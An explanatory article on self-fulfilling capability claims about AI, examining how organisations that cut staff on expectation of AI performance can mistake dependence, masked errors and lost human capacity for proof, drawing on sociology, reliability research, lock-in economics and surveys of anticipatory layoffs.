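# Self-fulfilling capability claims and premature AI deployment

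## What is a self-fulfilling capability claim?

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do, or soon will do, a task that people do now. It becomes self-fulfilling when an organisation believes it and makes it true by acting on it. The idea applies the sociological concept of the self-fulfilling prophecy to companies and public bodies that cut staff because they expect an artificial intelligence (AI) system to take over the work. The danger is that an organisation loses the people who could have done the task better or noticed the system's errors, and then treats its own reliance on the system as evidence that the cuts were sound.

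An imaginary insurer employs forty people to settle car-insurance claims. A supplier tells the board that its AI system will handle these claims by the spring, and demonstrates it doing so. In January the insurer dismisses thirty of the forty. By summer the system settles nearly every claim, the ten remaining handlers have time to look at only a few, and the chief executive tells shareholders that the supplier was right. The supplier may have been right, but these events don't show whether it was.

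Real firms have had to revise similar judgements. The news site Forkast reports that Ford rehired some 300 to 350 veteran engineers, and that Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company "misjudged what AI could do alone". Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, said in 2025 that his cost-cutting had "gone too far" and that quality had fallen. Klarna has since hired people for customer service again, though it rejects the word "reversal" and says its AI assistant still does the work of more than 800 roles. Somebody at each firm noticed a problem and said so, but cases in which nobody does are harder.

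### Capability and reliability

The insurer's board saw the system's capability, meaning what it can do at least some of the time. A claims department needs reliability, which is how consistently the system does the task correctly under real working conditions, including rare and hard cases.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time. They ran 18 AI models on 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, in conversation with a simulated customer, and the researchers checked whether each attempt changed the right records and no others. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts but got only 47.53% of the tasks right all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, solved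 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly 78% of them. A supplier who filmed Qwen's best run on each task could, without faking anything, show it completing almost 90% of the tasks.

An average success rate does not reveal the problem either. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves nine of the tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Another solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Both can pass 24 of the 40 runs, but a manager could safely give the second model its six tasks and could not safely give the first model any.

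Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and give the task a score of (2p − 1)². A system that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and nine successes in ten attempts give 0.64. They treat consistency as one dimension of reliability and add three more:

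- robustness, or whether performance holds up when a tool breaks or a customer words the request differently;
- predictability, or whether the system's stated confidence tracks its actual success;
- safety, or how much harm the failures do.

In a study of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended assistant tasks, while the match between confidence and success improved noticeably. The study used two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, so it shows that capability can improve without a matching improvement in reliability, but not that this always happens.

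Rabanser and colleagues also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a reviewer can stop the failures before they take effect. So the imaginary insurer needed a more reliable system in February than in December, although the system had not changed.

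### Merton's bank and Biggs's test

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their money, and since a bank never holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". He adds that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right from the beginning.

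Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. AI systems are harder to classify. A board's beliefs do not change how often a given system gets a given set of insurance claims right. But capability claims are rarely about accuracy alone. "It can do this job" and "it is better than our staff" are also claims about the job and the staff, and an organisation can change both.

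*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) turned Merton's idea into a test with two criteria. The first is a causal sequence in which X believes that Y is p, X therefore does b, and because of b, Y becomes p. For example, a teacher believes that a student has great ability and teaches that student better, and as a result the student does well. Y must actually become p. If the teacher only sees talent that is not there, that is confirmation bias. The second criterion is that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the sequence and think the belief reflected how things already were. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy because they understand that their shared expectation produces the behavior.

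Biggs tells the cases apart by asking what would have happened under a different belief. The teacher's belief caused the student's success if the same student would have done badly had the teacher thought them mediocre, but it was simply correct if the student would have excelled regardless. Likewise, if the insurer's system would now outperform the staff even had the board disbelieved the supplier and kept all forty, the supplier was right and the claim was not self-fulfilling.

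Critics of automation tend to give too little weight to the possibility that the predicted outcome would have happened anyway. Biggs reviews the research on bank runs and finds little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. The textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy may therefore be uncommon. The belief must also drive the behaviour, which is the first step of Biggs's test. A board that cites AI as the reason for cuts, but wanted a smaller wage bill anyway, does not meet this condition.

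Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects to counterfactual tests because nobody can observe what would have happened, and proposes a comparison over time instead. On this test, a theory fulfils itself if its prediction was false in an earlier period and true in a later one, and people's reaction to believing the theory was enough to cause the change. Harel has scientific theories in mind, but the method also applies to capability claims. An insurer that compared the system with its forty handlers in December has some evidence in summer about whether the claim was true all along; without that comparison, it has to guess. Even with a December record, the supplier may have improved the software in the meantime, in which case the claim came true because of the improvement rather than because people believed it.

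King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four elements.

- Credentials are whatever leads someone to treat a prediction as credible. They need not be evidence: reputation, wishful thinking and the example of others all count.
- Employment means that someone relies on the prediction.
- Employment-sensitivity means that the thing predicted can change in response to that reliance.
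- Realization means that the predicted outcome comes about because of it.

In the insurer's case, the capability claim's credentials are a demonstration and the supplier's good reputation, and its employment is the dismissal of thirty people. The claims department is sensitive to the dismissals because losing most of its staff changes it. Only realization is in dispute.

King and Mertens's account differs from Biggs's in two ways that matter for AI. They count a prediction as self-fulfilling even if the outcome would have happened anyway, as long as the prediction caused it. If next year's system would have beaten the forty handlers anyway, this year's dismissals could still have made the claim come true. They also don't require anyone to be mistaken about why the prediction came true. Doctors who expect a comatose patient to do badly may withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient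 dies. King and Mertens call the prognosis self-fulfilling even though everyone understands the connection. Biggs's narrower reading is more useful for capability claims, because a board that knows its own actions made the claim true will not take the result as proof of the supplier's foresight.

Most of the literature on self-fulfilling predictions concerns predictions that computers make about people, such as credit scores. Computer scientists study these as "performative prediction". *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that researchers on algorithmic fairness have given the ethics of such predictions little attention. A capability claim is instead a prediction that people make about a computer, and they then rearrange the work around that prediction.

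### Three things that can happen to a false claim

Suppose the supplier's claim was false in January. A year later it may have come true, it may only seem true, or it may no longer matter whether it is true.

The capability claim can come true without any improvement in the system. Suppose the system settles 85% of insurance claims correctly and the forty handlers used to manage 92%. The ten who remain now see few ordinary claims, lose practice, and train nobody. If their rate falls to 80%, the system is now "better than our staff". The insurer can also redesign the work by replacing free-text letters with fixed forms, refusing unusual policies, and sending awkward cases to an outside firm, until the only claims left are ones the system can settle. Such redesign is sometimes worthwhile, and much successful automation has depended on it, but it doesn't show that the system could have done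 the old work. Where people conclude that it does, the capability claim meets both of Biggs's criteria, and this is the only one of the three outcomes that is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense.

Apparent confirmation occurs when acting on a claim produces evidence for it without making it true. The system still does worse than the old staff would have done, but ten handlers find fewer errors than forty did, so the recorded error rate falls. King and Mertens distinguish between predictions that change the thing itself, as when a student learns more, and those that change only the measurement, as when a teacher who expects success marks the same exam generously. Predictive policing can work in the second way. When a computer marks a district as a crime hotspot, more officers go there and record more crime. Whether a claim can truly fulfil itself therefore depends largely on its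 wording. Having nobody left to record errors can make "Recorded errors will fall below 2%" true, but not "The system will make few errors".

Alternatively, the insurer may depend on the system whether or not the capability claim is true. The former handlers have found other jobs, the old software no longer runs, and new insurance claims arrive every morning. Even if an audit proved the system poor, the insurer would go on using it, at least for a while, because it has nothing else. Continued use then reflects the lack of alternatives and is no evidence for or against the capability claim.

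These outcomes can occur together in one organisation, but detecting them requires different evidence. A careful audit will expose a claim that only seems true. If the claim came true because the staff lost their skill, the audit would find that the system does outperform them, and only a record of how they performed before the cuts would show that their skill had declined. Nothing prompts anyone to look for this evidence, because in either case the visible result matches the forecast.

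### A bubble and a forecast about radiologists

An investment bubble tests these distinctions well because events confirm investors' expectations for a time and then refute them. Biggs uses the original Ponzi scheme of 1920 as an example. Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from trading postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. He paid early investors with later investors' money. They told their friends, the sums invested quadrupled every month, and in July about twenty thousand people invested. The scheme collapsed after a newspaper discovered that Ponzi had an earlier arrest for fraud. The collapse refuted the investors' expectations, whereas the failure that ends a bank run fulfils the prophecy.

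In Boston, the belief that the investment paid high returns was true for some months because people believed it. The payments seemed to confirm a second belief, that the coupon trade was profitable, which was never true. Replacing workers with AI can follow the same pattern. The insurer's wage bill falls in the first month, but the cost of wrongly settled claims may take years to appear, through complaints and lawsuits. The belief that the system saves money can therefore hold for several quarters because of the dismissals alone, and other insurers may copy the decision in that time. Any judgment about whether a capability claim is true should state the date it applies to.

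Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Harel gives an example from earlier literature in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat, growers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. A much-discussed possible example from AI is a remark made in 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because he said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. In the fuller quotation in The New Republic, he acknowledged that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already".

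The profession has grown since. The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% over the decade, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present for Hinton's 2016 prediction, cites a record 1,208 residency positions in 2025 and notes that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction,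 according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

Gans separates the prediction about machines from the advice about training, but the remark also makes two claims about the supply of radiologists. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists, "there will be few radiologists" would have been self-fulfilling, because a specialty without trainees dies out. "We've got plenty" would have been self-defeating, because a residency lasts five or six years and a halt in 2016 would have cut the supply of new radiologists from the early 2020s, just as caseloads were climbing (they rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025). The hospitals' decision would not have affected the accuracy of deep learning.

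Hospitals did not act on the forecast, and payment rules gave them little room to. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. King and Mertens's second element, employment of the prediction, was therefore mostly missing. The evidence for a self-defeating effect is thin. A resident writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and a practising radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about students being put off. If fear did reduce the number of applicants, the forecast slightly worsened the shortage that is now evidence against it. On present evidence, it was mainly a forecast about jobs that turned out wrong.

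### Premature deployment

Human capacity means the people, skills and working routines that an organisation needs to do a task, check it and teach it. Premature deployment is giving up human capacity for a task before anyone has shown that the system is reliable at that task. Whether a deployment is premature depends on what the organisation knew when it let people go. An insurer that dismisses thirty claims handlers on the basis of a demonstration has deployed prematurely, even if the system later proves excellent. The evidence needed to show reliability varies with the stakes, and a good test score is not enough on its own. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their own reliability metrics could be used to justify premature deployment if people treated a high score as sufficient.

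Using an unproven system early is therefore not premature deployment if the staff stay. The insurer could have let the system draft every settlement from the first day while forty handlers checked the drafts. It would have paid for both the system and the handlers for a while, but learned the system's error rate.

The definition also excludes hype that nobody acts on, however wrong it is. For example, medical schools did not follow Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. If they had, it would have led to premature deployment on a national scale.

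Ordinary project failure is the easiest thing to confuse with a self-fulfilling capability claim, because in both cases a system disappoints. In an ordinary failure, the organisation loses money and time, but people can see that the system does not work and can return to the old way of working. Premature deployment makes that return expensive or impossible before anyone knows whether the system works. In April 2026, Robert Half, a staffing firm with an interest in such findings, found that three in ten employers had cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them (Fortune, 2026). The figure does not show how many of those employers had tested their systems first, and it counts only employers that were able to rehire.

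## How does dependence come to look like proof?

The imaginary insurer dismissed thirty handlers on the strength of a demonstration. A more careful insurer would run a trial first, but it could still mistake dependence for proof. Events might go like this:

1. A supplier tells the board that its system can settle car-insurance claims.
2. The board trusts the supplier, which has a good name and has already signed up two competitors.
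3. The system settles real claims for three months while all forty handlers check its work. Customers notice no drop in quality.
4. The board dismisses thirty of the handlers.
5. The human comparison disappears. Nobody settles claims without the system any more, and the ten remaining handlers check too few to know how often it goes wrong.
6. A year later the system is still running, and the board takes this as evidence that it works.

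Nobody here has to be dishonest, or even especially careless. The board did run a trial, but it misread what the trial had tested.

### What the trial measures

The trial tests the system together with forty handlers, who correct its errors before customers see them. A board that looks only at what customers receive will credit the system with the handlers' work. Silent repair is this kind of correction by staff, which nobody counts when judging the system.

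Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right by itself, and r the share of its errors that staff catch and correct. Customers then receive a correct decision in a share a + (1 − a)r of cases, and the error log contains a share (1 − a)r. Suppose that a stays at 90% throughout and that r falls from 95% to 20% when the thirty handlers leave. (Ten people who checked a quarter of the claims as carefully as before would catch about 24% of the errors, so 20% assumes only a little haste.)

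| Per 10,000 claims | Trial, forty handlers | After the cuts, ten handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors staff catch and log | 950 | 200 |
| Errors that reach customers | 50 | 800 |
| Correct decisions delivered | 99.5% | 92% |

Logged errors fall from 9.5% of cases to 2% and the errors that reach customers rise sixteenfold, even though the system has not changed.

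A manager who sees the log fall to 2% might reasonably conclude that the supplier has improved the software, because the log would also have fallen to 2% if the handlers had stayed and the system's accuracy had risen to 97.9%. But the manager can't determine both a and r from that one figure. To separate them, someone has to re-examine a random sample of settled claims, including claims that no handler flagged.

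The cuts may still have been sensible. If the forty handlers used to settle 88% of claims correctly without the system, customers are now better off at 92%, and the insurer pays less in wages. If the handlers used to manage 95%, customers are worse off. But the board can't expect the trial's 99.5% to continue. With only a fifth of errors caught, the system would have to reduce its own error rate from 10% to about 0.6% to reach that figure again.

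The model leaves out some important factors, most obviously complaints. If one wronged customer in ten complains, complaints rise from 5 to 80 per 10,000 claims, and somebody at the insurer will probably ask why. Silent repair is therefore most misleading when the people affected can't recognise an error or when they gain from it. A customer whose claim the system wrongly rejects may assume the policy didn't cover the damage, and a customer it overpays is unlikely to complain.

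Financial results don't show whether a deployment is harmful or beneficial either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm in which AI raises short-run output in both cases, and the wage bill falls whether or not the firm is still training successors to its experienced staff. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes the same difficulty with individual workers: a junior analyst who writes a memo with a lot of AI help and one who writes it unaided hand in documents that nobody can tell apart, although only the second has had the practice.

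### Errors without an error signal

People usually discover that a forecast was bad when events contradict it. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions remove this warning, and they call the result "errors without error signals". They imagine a city where a software bug has made the daily predictions of crime hotspots essentially random. Three police captains trust the predictions and use them differently.

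Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so after a month the predictions look good. Captain Rotation only changes which officers patrol the hotspots, so that everyone shares the difficult work, and finds no more crime there than elsewhere. Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and recorded crime there is lower than forecast. Captain Rotation and Captain Avoidance both have a reason to ask what went wrong, but Captain Deployment has little or none and may well be pleased.

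A board that cuts its checkers is in Captain Deployment's position, because its own decision produces the records that seem to confirm the forecast. King and Mertens add that diligent checking may not reveal the problem. Comparing predictions with outcomes is normally good practice, and may be the only check available in a complicated organisation, but a self-fulfilling prediction passes it. A control group, in which nobody acts on the prediction, would expose the problem. An insurer could create one by letting a regional office keep working the old way, though firms in a hurry seldom want to pay for that.

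The mistake can also grow. Captain Deployment trusts the data scientists more after a good month and relies on them more the next. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop, and point out that it strengthens whatever made the prediction believable, even if it was a poor reason. If the board trusted the supplier because two competitors had signed up, a low error count will make copying competitors look like a sound method, and the board may copy them again when it considers home insurance.

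This philosophical argument uses hypothetical police captains, so it doesn't establish how often real organisations miss their errors. Ford and Klarna did notice problems. But the argument explains why noticing an error requires information that the decision has not altered.

### A harmful model with a good score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved a medical version of this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. When doctors use a model's forecasts of how patients will fare to decide whom to treat, patients can be harmed while the model's measured discrimination stays the same or improves. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who go on to have an outcome above those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

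The paper's main example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most from it. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap the model predicted.

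Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the change, only 20 of the fast-growing group survive, while the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors. Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises to about 0.71.

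The formal result covers a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, treatment now depends on the forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and goes only to patients with a good forecast, the AUC cannot fall. A higher AUC means that the better-off group now does better still if doctors used to treat no one, but if they used to treat everyone, it means that they have withdrawn a helpful treatment from the patients who were already worse off. The AUC can also fall because a treatment works, as when doctors give a drug to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack and it prevents the heart attacks that the model predicted.

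Calibration, the other common measure, doesn't solve this problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no useful difference, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. They recommend judging a model by what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that randomly selects which caregivers may use it.

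A good score after people have acted on a prediction doesn't show that acting on it was wise, and this lesson applies to claims about AI too. A firm with many branches could also copy the randomised trial before dismissing anyone. The theorem itself mostly doesn't apply, because it concerns a model that ranks many patients, whereas "this system can do the job" is a single claim and has no AUC.

The theorem applies more closely to an insurer that uses a risk score to decide which claims a person will review. Suppose handlers used to review every claim and now review only those with high scores. More errors then get through among the low-scoring claims, the gap between the two groups narrows, and by the theorem's logic the AUC should fall, which would be a warning. But an insurer learns of most errors only if somebody looks, whereas a hospital learns of a death whoever treated the patient.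 If nobody reviewed the low-scoring claims, the log would contain almost no errors among them, and the measured AUC could rise. In this respect the insurer is worse off than the hospital, because it has also lost the outcome data.

### Why a weak system can be worth keeping

Suppose that an audit does reveal the errors. The board may keep the system anyway, and it may be right to.

Suppose the forty handlers' work was worth 100 a year after wages. Before the cuts, the board had reason to replace them only with a system worth more than 100 a year. After the cuts, bringing them back would cost K in recruiting and training. If K is 120 and the board spreads it over four years, that is 30 a year, so going back is worth only 70 a year. The board will now keep any system worth more than 70. It would keep a system worth 80, which it had no reason to adopt, because going back to the handlers would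 gain 20 a year for four years at a cost of 120.

In general, if people deliver H a year and the board expects to recover the rebuilding cost K over T years, it adopts a system worth more than H a year and keeps one worth more than H − K/T. A board that looks ten years ahead would keep any system worth more than 88, while one that must recover the cost within a year would keep a system of any positive value. If former handlers settle into other careers and K rises to 200, the four-year threshold drops to 50. The standard the system has to meet therefore falls as the organisation becomes more dependent on it.

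Continued use is therefore weaker evidence about the system than it seems. It suggests only that the system is worth more than 70, while the supplier claimed it was worth more than 100.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) derives a similar gap for a population of workers. In the model, a worker without AI produces output equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1, while a worker with AI produces b regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, and workers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, the population returns to unaided work only if b falls below a much lower threshold, 0.32 at the model's default settings. Anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and may go back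 to using AI before becoming skilled enough for others to copy. This lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget.

Lambiotte also simulates a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, by raising the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the advantage lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. If workers reconsider their habits about once a week, two extra weeks after roughly four months make the difference between temporary use and lasting dependence. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so these durations are only illustrative. The gap between the two thresholds is a more robust finding, since it also appears when workers copy one another by different rules.

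A firm can also become dependent on AI without anyone misjudging the system. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that a manager who fully foresees the loss of skill can still rationally adopt AI, because the gains come early and the losses late. The worker ends up less productive than before adoption, but to outsiders the firm still looks like one that tried AI and was satisfied enough to continue.

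### Lock-in and the keyboard dispute

Economists have studied related cases as lock-in, which in this literature means being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, according to FindLaw's reference entry. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Small random events can give one technology an early lead, which attracts more adopters, and the economy may settle on an inferior option that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge. Expectations about what others will choose can make this worse.

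The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals with more sensible layouts were coming onto the market. Then teachers began teaching touch typing on QWERTY. David argues that the layout stuck because typists' habits had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and retraining was expensive. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David adds that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to, which is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

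The history is disputed. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that the rival Dvorak layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. A US government study in 1956 failed to confirm that result, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular article. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. David later defended the general theory, but conceded that judging how much lock-in matters involves difficult questions about what would otherwise have happened.

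The objections weaken QWERTY as an example of a bad technology surviving, but they don't affect the adopt-versus-keep calculation, which requires only a large rebuilding cost. If anything, they support the narrower point that survival is ambiguous evidence of quality, since a century of use has not settled whether QWERTY is any good. Researchers could still test typists on both layouts, whereas an insurer that has lost its handlers can't run the equivalent experiment.

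Arthur's theory also describes a market of many adopters, whereas the insurer can trap itself alone. The theory fits insurers more closely when the whole industry makes the same cuts. Experienced handlers become scarce, training courses close, and K rises for every firm. David's account suggests that no single firm would fix this, because employers have little reason to pay for general skills that staff can take to a competitor. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's equation to AI. In its version, the quality of results may rise at first as more people delegate, but beyond some point it falls because errors spread and people become less able to judge the output. Even then, each person still has a reason to keep delegating.

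### Masking and erosion

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) combines many of these points into a five-step account, mainly about software development. First, AI produces plausible output that seems to replace human work. Second, managers and policymakers infer that it has also replaced the ability behind the work. Third, organisations hire less, run smaller teams and rely more on outside platforms. Fourth, problems build up unnoticed, as the remaining staff spend time checking output, undocumented knowledge leaves with the people who held it, and fewer juniors learn the trade. Fifth, as many firms do the same, whole industries become less resilient, beginners have fewer ways to enter them, and a few suppliers gain more power.

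Rohde calls the early misjudgement "masking" and the later loss of human capacity "erosion". The distinction matters in practice because a good audit can end masking in a week, while erosion may take years to repair. Under the silent-repair model, masking should be strongest during the trial, when a full staff is still correcting the errors and the board is deciding whom to keep.

Rohde presents the paper as a conceptual synthesis and offers no new data. The support for each step comes from a different literature, and no study that Rohde cites follows one organisation through all five steps. A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is among the best evidence for masking. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster, which shows how wrong people can be about a tool they use every day. The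 trial provides no evidence about erosion, and its tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of current systems.

Rohde acknowledges contrary evidence from DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which found higher output in many teams that use AI, especially those with strong engineering practices. Rohde replies that such gains are most convincing where people still review the work, so they don't show that a firm can do without the reviewers. This is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to refute, because when a firm does well after cutting staff, the harm may not have appeared yet. A convincing counterexample would be a firm that measured its staff's work before the cuts, had outsiders check random samples of its work for several years afterwards, and found no decline even in the rare and difficult cases.

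## Why are people removed before the system is proven?

The more careful version of the imaginary insurer waited for a trial before dismissing anyone, but many real employers report acting sooner. An anticipatory cut is a reduction in staff or hiring based on what an employer expects AI to do rather than what it has done.

The best-known evidence comes from Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, co-founders of an advisory firm, the Return on AI Institute. In December 2025 they surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) reports that only 2% said their organisation had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains.

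Accounts of the survey disagree about a third figure, 60%. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* gives it as the share of organisations that cut headcount in anticipation of AI, and quotes the full report as counting "actual or planned" reductions. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) gives almost 60% as the share that reduced or froze hiring. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* (Hoque, Davenport and Scade) uses 60% for firms that had laid people off or reduced hiring with a stated connection to AI. The numbers would be consistent if about 60% had cut headcount or planned to, and roughly another 30% had only slowed hiring, but this is a guess from the totals.

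The institute's headline ratio of thirty to one, which is 60% divided by 2%, overstates the difference. The 60% includes planned reductions and apparently counts cuts of any size, while the 2% counts only large cuts that firms had already made. Neither figure includes small cuts based on working AI. The institute also sells advice on getting value from AI, so it benefits if executives think their peers are doing this badly. But even if ten times as many firms had made small cuts based on working AI as had made large ones, expectation would still be the more common reason.

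### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys make the effect of AI on jobs look small. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39%. Vanessa Parli of Stanford University's AI institute told CIO Dive that expected cuts have tended to exceed actual ones.

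Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks and Duke University surveyed 734 finance executives around the end of 2025. The executives' answers imply that AI will remove about 500,000 American jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the total, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Half said that AI would not replace any roles at their company. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that AI had had no major impact on their firms so far, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026). *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026), apparently drawing on the same survey, reports that more than 90% saw no effect on employment.

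Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys counted different things. Davenport and Srinivasan counted organisations, whereas the 0.4% is a share of jobs. A company of 5,000 that leaves ten posts vacant because of AI counts fully in the first kind of survey but barely changes the result of the second.

Large firms also expect more job cuts from AI than small ones do. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% in 2026, while small ones expected a slight increase. In S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026*, large firms expecting AI to remove jobs outnumbered those expecting it to add them by 13 percentage points, but among small firms, those expecting it to add jobs led by 3 points. A survey of large companies will therefore produce more alarming results. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of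 British firms* (2026) reports that 52% of finance chiefs in an October 2026 Deloitte survey of large British businesses expected AI to cut headcount, although most thought AI adoption was at an early stage.

Survey answers about planned AI-related job cuts can vary widely with the wording of the question. The accounting firm KPMG found that 9% of chief executives of large American firms planned such cuts in 2026, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). When KPMG had earlier asked chief executives worldwide about reductions "in some areas" over two to five years, 35% said yes. The consultancy Mercer asked about any reduction within two years and got 99%, as Tech.co's *Study* reports.

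AI also appears to affect hiring more often than existing jobs. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the website Resume.org, 9% said that AI had fully replaced some roles, while 45% said that it had partly reduced the need for new hires (*The Great Turnover* (2026)). A hiring freeze attracts less attention than a layoff and is easier to reverse in the first year. But if it lasts, retirements and resignations reduce the insurer's forty handlers to thirty, with no trainees to replace those who left.

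Anticipatory cuts seem to be common, especially at large firms, but they are mostly small and mostly made by hiring less. Hoque and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI slowed American job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year. They also cite a survey of 600 human-resources leaders whose firms had made AI-driven layoffs, in which nearly a quarter admitted that nobody had tested the business case first. That figure is the closest these surveys come to a direct measure of premature deployment. Most of the surveys predate the stronger AI systems of 2026, so the share of cuts based on working AI may have risen since.

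### Block's bet

The most prominent case is Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would dismiss about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and better work, and that the tools were improving every week. He thought most companies were "late" to realise this and predicted that the majority would make similar changes within a year.

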